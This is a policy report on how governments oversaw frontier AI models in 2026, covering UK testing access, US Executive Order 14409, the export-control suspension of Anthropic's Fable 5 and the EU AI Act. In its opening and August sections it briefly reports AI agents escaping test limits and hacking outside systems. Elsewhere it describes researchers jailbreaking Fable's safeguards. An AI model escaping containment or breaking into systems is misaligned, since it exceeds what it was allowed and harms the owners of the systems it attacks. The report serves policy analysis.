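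Pressure increased after July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient, in a letter published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). That month, more than 70 members of the Commons and Lords urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence. The government replied that this was not the right approach, Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

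The government's aims are less clear. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes it as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Within a week, the government had announced security plans that included changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026).

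The most direct call for new powers came on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of statutory powers for model access. Others concern independent checks on companies' safety claims, evidence of safety before release, and a power to stop.

A legal right of access might not have changed what happened in September. Parliament can set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it can't overrule the US government, and a developer facing conflicting demands from the two governments might delay its British launch. Companies may also be less open with a regulator than with a research partner. The case for a statute is still fairly strong, because a statute would stop a company from skipping or postponing a test for its own convenience.

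The institute has influence with ministers, though it has no power over companies. On 29 November it sent Burnham a letter about AI systems that help to build their successors. The institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports. He said he would seek an agreement on AI among the G-20 countries in 2027, when Britain leads the group, and named independent verification as one of his principles.

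### Institutes in other countries

Several governments have set up similar bodies. In November 2024 ten members formed an international network of AI safety institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have tested some models jointly, mainly to check whether different teams get the same results from the same test. In December 2025 the network replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science", and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. Membership does not give an institute the right to access any company's models.

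Germany decided in 2026 to found its own institute. Unlike Britain, Germany is subject to the EU's AI Act, so German testers could in principle help to evaluate models that the AI Office has obtained under its legal powers.

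## The 2026 US order: Executive Order 14409 and its classified cyber tests

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary government review of AI models that are unusually good at hacking. The NSA decides which models qualify, using classified tests. Developers can then give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before they release it to a first group of outside users. The administration finished the detailed rules in August but showed them only to companies it had chosen.

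### Mythos Preview and the withdrawn draft

The order was a response to one model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and, instead of releasing it to the public, offered it to members of Project Glasswing, a cyber-defence programme. Anthropic (2026) named eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. The model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in critical infrastructure. Anthropic attributed this to the model's general ability to understand and modify complex software. If that is right, other developers' models were likely to become good at hacking as they improved at programming.

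Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms, according to the Associated Press report *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported in late April that the NSA and CAISI could use the model, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could not. CISA defends civilian federal networks, so it had an obvious need for the model.

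By 20 May the White House had a draft order that would have let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to trusted partners, according to PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026), which quotes the text. Trump was due to sign it the next day in front of technology executives but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that the order "could have been a blocker" and that he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China, as The Washington Times (2026) reported.

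Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had reportedly objected to parts of the draft, while OpenAI reportedly supported it. Some critics feared that a 90-day review would delay products, and others that it would stop companies from sharing models with allied countries that do their own safety testing, which is roughly what happened to the UK institute in September.

Trump signed the final order without an audience, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. Its section on frontier models closely follows the draft, including the NSA's role and the clause on licensing. The main change was to shorten the 90-day period to 30 days.

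### What section 3 provides

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to produce two things. The first was a "classified benchmarking process" to measure models' advanced cyber abilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies are to share these assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so developers have no right to see them.

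The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) then adds that the NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Read literally, that could mean only that the director sets the threshold. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) takes it to mean that the director also decides which models meet it, and most commentators agree. This reading seems more practical, since someone has to decide and the order names nobody else.

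The second product was a voluntary framework, under which a developer can do three things:

1. It can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered.
2. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property apply to this access.
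3. It can work with the government to choose the trusted partners, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The order sets no consequence for a bad test result. Agencies that find a model alarming can use the remaining days to repair their own systems or try to persuade the developer to change its plans, but section 3 does not let them stop the release.

Section 3 ends by ruling out any reading that would authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". This was a small concession. As Just Security points out, the administration could not lawfully have created such a system without relying on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or getting a new one from Congress. The clause also limits only section 3. Another part of the order preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, one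 of those powers, against two Anthropic models.

### How to count the 30 days

The order sets the review in a period of up to 30 days before the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. Press accounts, including O'Brien's report and Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, often describe the review as lasting up to 30 days before public release.

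If a developer plans to give a model to banks and power companies on 31 October and to the public on 1 December, the government's access under the order could begin on 1 October. If the period were counted from the public release instead, access could not begin until 1 November, a day after the partners received the model.

The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer could offer ten and still comply with the order. The order doesn't require developers to wait for the government's results, and it doesn't explain what happens when a developer skips the partner stage and releases a model to everyone at once. In that case, the days presumably count from the public release date.

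Thirty days is fairly generous for testing, more than four times as long as the British institute and Apollo had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is much less generous for repairs, because a hospital or small utility may need months to fix a known flaw.

### Who does what

The order gives tasks to many officials and agencies, including the president's science adviser, who advises on the tests and on which models are covered. Five others have these roles:

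| Body | Tests and framework | Other work under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Joint designer | Leads a clearinghouse for software flaws |
| NSA | Joint designer; its director makes the determination on covered models | Advises on the clearinghouse |
| CISA | Joint designer; advises the NSA director | Issues binding cyber-defence instructions to civilian agencies |
| National Cyber Director, a White House official | Advises the designers and the NSA director | Advises on the clearinghouse and on CISA's instructions |
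| NIST | Advises the designers | None named |

The Treasury's place on this list is surprising, and neither the draft nor the final order explains its role. The most likely reason is that it oversees the security of the financial system, which Bessent had worried about since April. Its clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and decide which patches are most urgent. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury did not specifically request money for this in its 2027 budget, and the order relies on funds that agencies already have.

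CISA must also look beyond federal networks and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. However, Axios noted that Trump had earlier made significant cuts to the agency's staff and funding.

NIST has the smallest role of the five. The other agencies had to consult its director while designing the tests and the framework, but the order does not list NIST among the bodies that advise on which models are covered. The order doesn't mention CAISI, even though CAISI already has agreements with developers.

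National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which Trump signed three days after the order, adds to the NSA's duties by directing its AI Security Center to work with the Defense Department, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and industry to protect data centres and advanced models. The Congressional Research Service says this work could include joint testing, shared research and technical help. The memorandum also directs agencies to bring in the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

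The NSA is therefore both a tester and a customer of these models. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that "we want access to all the models". Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that the agency was already using a version of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks, and was studying how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. This experience probably makes the NSA a better judge of models' hacking ability than any civilian office. But using the models also gives the agency a reason to want early access that is unrelated to whether they are safe to release.

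### The August framework

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. The official did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report results, according to Rozen's Reuters report, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026).

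The next day, White House staff went through the framework with a group of companies. According to Forlini's sources, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms attended. The administration told them it would not publish the framework.

The framework's known contents come from anonymous sources who spoke to Axios. By their account, a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that poses national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define either of those conditions. During the 30-day review, only some employees can use the model, which must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several offices take part in the review. The administration encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which makes sense because an early version may behave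 differently from the released one.

Most surprisingly, the framework excludes open-weight models, though nothing in the order required it to. It reportedly also rules out any reading of its terms that would restrict open models after release. On the day companies learned of the exclusion, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference that he wanted American open-source AI to become the preferred choice of "planet Earth", as Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported.

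The exclusion may help American developers compete with Chinese ones, but it is hard to justify on security grounds. An early review matters more for open models than for closed ones because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. The exclusion adds little security risk while the most capable American models are closed, but it would add much more if an open one caught up.

Officials told the companies in August that they would hold a public event about the framework later that month, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued federal agencies over the framework, as Hale reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026), and a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups called for its publication. The White House had still not released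 the framework by 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

### Use on the autumn models

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the clearest known case of a review after August. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that the administration had examined the model before its release on 3 September. According to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), he called the review "a productive process" and said that although it was voluntary, "we of course did it".

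The model was a clear candidate for the programme because OpenAI had rated it "Critical" for cyber ability, its first model to reach that level. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), with the right tools the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The overview describes OpenAI's own tests and safeguards but doesn't mention the government's review, so outsiders can't tell how long the agencies had the model, what they found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

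It is less clear how regularly the government has used the framework. A week before Altman's remarks, Kosiba would not name the companies talking to the NSA or confirm that any had supplied an unreleased model. In September, the senior official told Politico that the government secured American systems before partners received any new frontier model. This suggests that reviews had become routine, but it doesn't confirm a review of any particular model, such as GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

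Some reviews also took place before the framework existed. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. The framework may therefore have mostly formalised what the largest companies were already doing.

### Criticism of the design

Because the threshold in Trump's order is classified, a developer has to ask whether its model is covered. Biden's order used compute thresholds, so a company could calculate this before training began. Having to ask is a modest burden for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose staff helped shape the framework and can call the White House, but a larger one for a company that has never seen the document. Semafor reports concern in the industry that such companies may not volunteer because they know too little about the process.

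Breaking Defense (2026) correctly reports that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking, even though the rest of the system is voluntary. But the order itself imposes no duty on the developer of a covered model. The covered-model designation matters mainly because of how the government might use it informally.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy paper by Mingyan Liu, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the order overall, but told the Associated Press that so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it is fighting, such as Anthropic. The director must consult other officials, but they all work for the same president, and the order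 gives none of them a veto.

The choice of trusted partners may be even more open to abuse, because early access is valuable. A bank that gets a powerful model a month before its rivals can repair its systems first, and may also gain a commercial advantage. Neither the order nor anything published since sets out who qualifies. The Center for American Progress, which considers the arrangement a de facto licensing system, imagines an administration secretly accepting the Republican National Committee as a partner before an election and refusing its Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but under the current rules the public might never find out if it did.

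The tests also cover only cyber abilities. Biden's order and his 2024 memorandum also dealt with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and with models that evade human control. Under section 3, a model that gave excellent help with making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The framework reportedly refers to "national security risks", which could be broader, but the scope is unclear without a definition. CAISI and its partner agencies can still test for other dangers under their voluntary agreements, but those tests don't come with the order's 30-day head start, and CAISI no longer publishes standalone reports on American models.

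### The government's reasons and a proposed remedy

The White House defended the order's narrow scope when Trump signed it. It said the order aimed to secure critical infrastructure and strengthen the government's own cyber defences, and that overseeing all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Hacking was also the danger that had just appeared, and early access helps defenders most directly against it because they can use the same model to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

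The government has good reason to keep the tests themselves secret. They may draw on flaws and methods that only the NSA knows about, and published test questions can end up in a model's training data, which makes later scores meaningless. These reasons don't apply to the framework, which the order did not classify. The White House official told Axios only that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" an unclassified document to everyone. The government could publish the framework's confidentiality rules, its criteria for partners and a general description of covered models without revealing the tests.

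Liu's paper proposes two changes that would leave the tests classified. Under the first, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, are laboratories that outside organisations run mainly for a government sponsor. They have secure facilities and staff who know the subject, and their contracts restrict other work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services for federal use. Under the second change, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the functions those partners perform.

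The second proposal is easier to adopt and would do more to prevent favouritism, because a rejected company could compare itself with the published criteria. The assessors would help catch technical errors, but they would take up part of a 30-day window that is already short for repairs. They would also be less independent than they sound, because their contracts separate them from AI companies but tie them to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

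## The export-control order against Anthropic's models and the delayed release of GPT-5.6

Ten days after President Trump signed an order that described government review as voluntary, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models without a licence. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so on 12 June 2026 it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later, at the White House's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of customers whose names it had shared with the government. Anthropic's public model was available again by 1 July, and GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July.

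### Fable 5 and the Amazon report

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the public and relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous hacking requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately set these classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous.

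The US government had seen the model before its release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak. A Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), adds that the government had approved the release, citing only a person close to Anthropic.

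Within three days, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, told the government that its researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

How serious this was is still disputed. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic says the finding was minor. It gave the same tasks to other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

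That comparison is the best public evidence on the question, and it suggests that the examples in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing new. It doesn't show what a skilled attacker could have got from Fable by using the same technique on harder targets. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself and had a great deal of money at stake. But more than 80 outside cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, and at least one outside researcher who saw the underlying work described it as defensive research, according to Tech Policy Press.

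### The letter of 12 June

The government first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A senior official told Fox Business that the company did not take the problem seriously and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic said that there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source also said that officials gave no details and wanted the model down within 90 minutes.

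At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. He cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, but he didn't mention a jailbreak or explain what evidence he had.

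The ban covered everyone except American citizens, permanent residents and American organisations. Taken literally, it applied to the British testers who had just helped examine Fable. It also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the company might need some of them to fix the safeguards.

The letter was an awkward response to a jailbreak because it barred only foreigners from using the model, and an American criminal could have used the same technique as a Chinese spy. The ban became a complete shutdown only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality.

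It is unclear how much testing lay behind the decision. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this was CAISI's job. But Transformer had reported that CAISI played only a peripheral part. In a secondhand account, The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5* cites a White House official as saying that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof".

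Despite weeks of reassuring tests before the release, the government seems to have acted mainly on one company's red-teaming, which it spent at most three days checking. That isn't unreasonable in itself, because a new way past the safeguards matters more than earlier failures to find one. But the government has never published its evaluation, and Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence before the ban.

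### The legal mechanism

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company privately that a particular export now needs a licence, with immediate effect and no public consultation. Export rules normally apply to published lists of goods, countries and buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Kessler told the committee that the letter did not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

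Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
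- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second provision is tied to particular countries, but the letter applied equally to a bank in Canada. Mayer Brown thinks the models' hacking ability gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies. It also says using those grounds for a worldwide licence requirement was unprecedented.

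Treating remote use as an export was a bigger departure. Someone who uses Fable sends text to a server and gets text back, while the model's weights stay on the server. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no source code or technology is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to bring such use under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

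The government could point to the "deemed export" rule, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The rule requires a "release" of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt is not a release, because the user never sees the weights, architecture or source code.

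One possible objection is that access to a model eventually gives the technology away, because distillation lets a competitor copy much of the model's ability. The essay responds that programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the deemed-export rule still doesn't cover that version. If slow and difficult copying doesn't count as a release there, it is hard to see why it should for a model.

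Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might be an export. This avoids the problem of release, because the user clearly receives the answer. But it would justify controls only on dangerous answers, whereas Lutnick's letter covered every use of the models, including homework help. To defend a total ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

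Rozenshtein called the legal authority "plausible". That seems right for the models' weights and perhaps for some of their answers, but the case for banning all foreign use looks weak.

No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington. It asked the judge to cancel the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. The government can therefore use the same legal theory again, and the next company to receive such a letter will have no ruling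 to rely on.

### The partial exemption and CAISI's retest

Anthropic's technical staff met officials in Washington on 15 June and stayed in almost daily contact with them. Tom Brown, a co-founder, led the company's meetings with Lutnick, while Amodei took a hands-off role, which reportedly reduced friction. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that on 18 June four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick what analysis his department had done and whether rival models could face the same treatment.

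On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence, but Fable remained unavailable. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number at more than 100 American companies and agencies. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

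The less protected model thus came back first, which makes sense if the government cared mostly about who was using the models. Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that a model would end up with the wrong people. A short list of known customers reduces that risk whatever the model can do. No published test result played a part in this decision.

Tests mattered much more for Fable. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but the classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after this change, and Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong".

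CAISI has not published those results, so the public has only Anthropic's one-sentence summary, which covers both the old safeguards and the new ones. If the summary is accurate, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that were in place when the department imposed the ban.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. His letter, described in a Reuters report by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, recorded that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to tell it about malicious activity. Anthropic published a longer list of commitments. It would:

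1. give designated agencies earlier access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with its own staff on hand to help;
2. investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, tell the government about them, and share the new safeguards for testing;
3. set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for the government's tests;
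4. work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Much of this extended the testing agreement Anthropic had signed with CAISI in 2024, but Lutnick now reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score jailbreaks. The proposal would rate each one on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak Amazon found would score low on at least the first measure. A common scale would not have settled the argument in June, but it would have given officials more to go on than the two sides' conflicting descriptions of the jailbreak as "grave" and "minor".

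### OpenAI's limited launch

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 at first to government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

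OpenAI agreed, and the preview began the next day. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent the government the names of customers and got feedback on them. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept good tools from users and cyber-defenders. It complied with the request because it thought this was "the strongest path to broader availability".

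In its own tests, OpenAI rated Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, below its "Critical" threshold for cyber ability. Sol had found bugs in the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, along with some components of an attack, but had not put together a complete working attack on its own. Officials cited security concerns but have not identified any test of their own that led to the request. They may simply have wanted time, since the agencies had until August to finish the review process that Trump's order called for.

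Testing played a clearer part in the general release. A source told Axios that CAISI ran additional tests and that OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer CAISI's questions. Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that the models would be generally available on 9 July. The limited release lasted 13 days.

Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its discussions with Lutnick, Bessent and other officials, but he gave no details (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). The changes could have been important repairs to the safeguards or small concessions to get the model released, and no public information shows which.

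### Is this licensing?

After Axios reported that the administration had given GPT-5.6 a "green light", a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the licensing clause in Executive Order 14409, but that clause does not restrict export controls.

The official's description was wrong in Anthropic's case. Between 12 and 30 June, the company legally needed a licence before a foreigner could use Fable, and Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for one. The requirement was formal rather than "de facto", although it applied to only two models and, on paper, only to foreigners.

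GPT-5.6 is the harder case because OpenAI could legally have gone ahead with the wide launch it was preparing. The Center for American Progress infers from the order of events that OpenAI had little real choice, because it had just seen the government take its main competitor's best models off the market. OpenAI's own explanation supports this inference about its motives. It described compliance as the quickest way to a general release, so it presumably expected refusal to take longer.

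Kessler made the threat fairly explicit in July, when Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked him whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. The review is legally voluntary, but developers that decline it risk having the distribution of their models restricted.

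Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result "effectively a backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, described it as "informal" licensing without consistent rules. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says that even the administration did not seem to know what a developer had to do to get a powerful model approved. An ordinary licensing system at least has published criteria and some way to appeal.

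The label fits the events of June and July 2026. It fits later events less well, because the government has not publicly used export controls against another model and Altman called that autumn's review of GPT-6 Astra productive, though both could also mean that the threat of export controls is working.

The government may still have been right to step in. The Center for American Progress, one of the system's harshest critics, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless, sets out the case for the suspension: if officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners serious cyber abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical details later. That argument has some force three days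 after a launch, with hundreds of millions of potential users. Keeping the model suspended for two and a half weeks without publishing any reason is much harder to defend.

### Whether the government singled out Anthropic

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. Early in 2026 it refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department then designated the company a "supply-chain risk", which stopped contractors from using its AI in their work for the military. When the June letter became public, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated, writing that "every passing day proves why that was the right move". Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities.

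The government's earlier conduct, however, seems more like a specific worry about security than a search for a pretext. Some weeks before the ban, officials considered export controls after Anthropic gave a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos, reportedly because they thought the company had close links to China. They held off when Anthropic withdrew the access. The request to OpenAI two weeks after the ban also shows that the government's concern extended beyond Anthropic.

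Still, OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order with criminal penalties a few hours after the first phone calls. This was partly because OpenAI agreed and Anthropic, by the government's account, did not. Anthropic's bad relationship with the government probably also made officials quicker to assume that it was stalling. No one can check whether they would have given another company more time, because there is no published standard for how serious a jailbreak has to be.

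## The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission standing powers to do much of what the US government did to Anthropic by letter in June 2026. The Commission can demand a developer's test results, examine a model itself and have the developer withdraw it from the European market, and the Act sets conditions for each step. Most of this 2024 law deals with particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, but one chapter covers general-purpose models. Its duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. In the next four months, it sent developers formal questions but announced no test of its own, no withdrawal and no fine.

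### Which models carry the extra duties

Under Article 51 of the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. A model is presumed to have high impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can change this threshold without a new law. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific advisers.

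Article 52 requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing in advance, so the deadline can fall before training has finished. The example model from the first section, which needs 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP over six weeks, would pass 10²⁵ about 12 days into training, but its developer would have known that from the plan. The Commission should therefore hear about such a model before there is a finished model to test.

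A provider can argue in its notification that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. The argument must rest on what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

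### What Article 55 requires

Article 55, reproduced in full by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, gives providers of these models four extra duties:

1. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing, the Act's term for red-teaming.
2. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks from developing the model as well as from selling and using it.
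3. They must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible remedies.
4. They must protect the model and the computers it runs on against cyberattack.

Unlike Biden's 2023 order, the Act makes the testing itself compulsory. Recital 114 of its preamble, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, calls for evaluation, "in particular" before a model first goes on the market. But the provider does the testing and doesn't need the Commission's approval to release the model.

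### The Code of Practice, step by step

Article 55 doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, fills in the detail. It is a voluntary document that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts appointed by the Commission spent nine months drafting its Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. Under Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a provider goes through these steps:

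1. It writes a framework that sets out its risk tiers, meaning levels of dangerous capability, and the protections it expects to need at each one.
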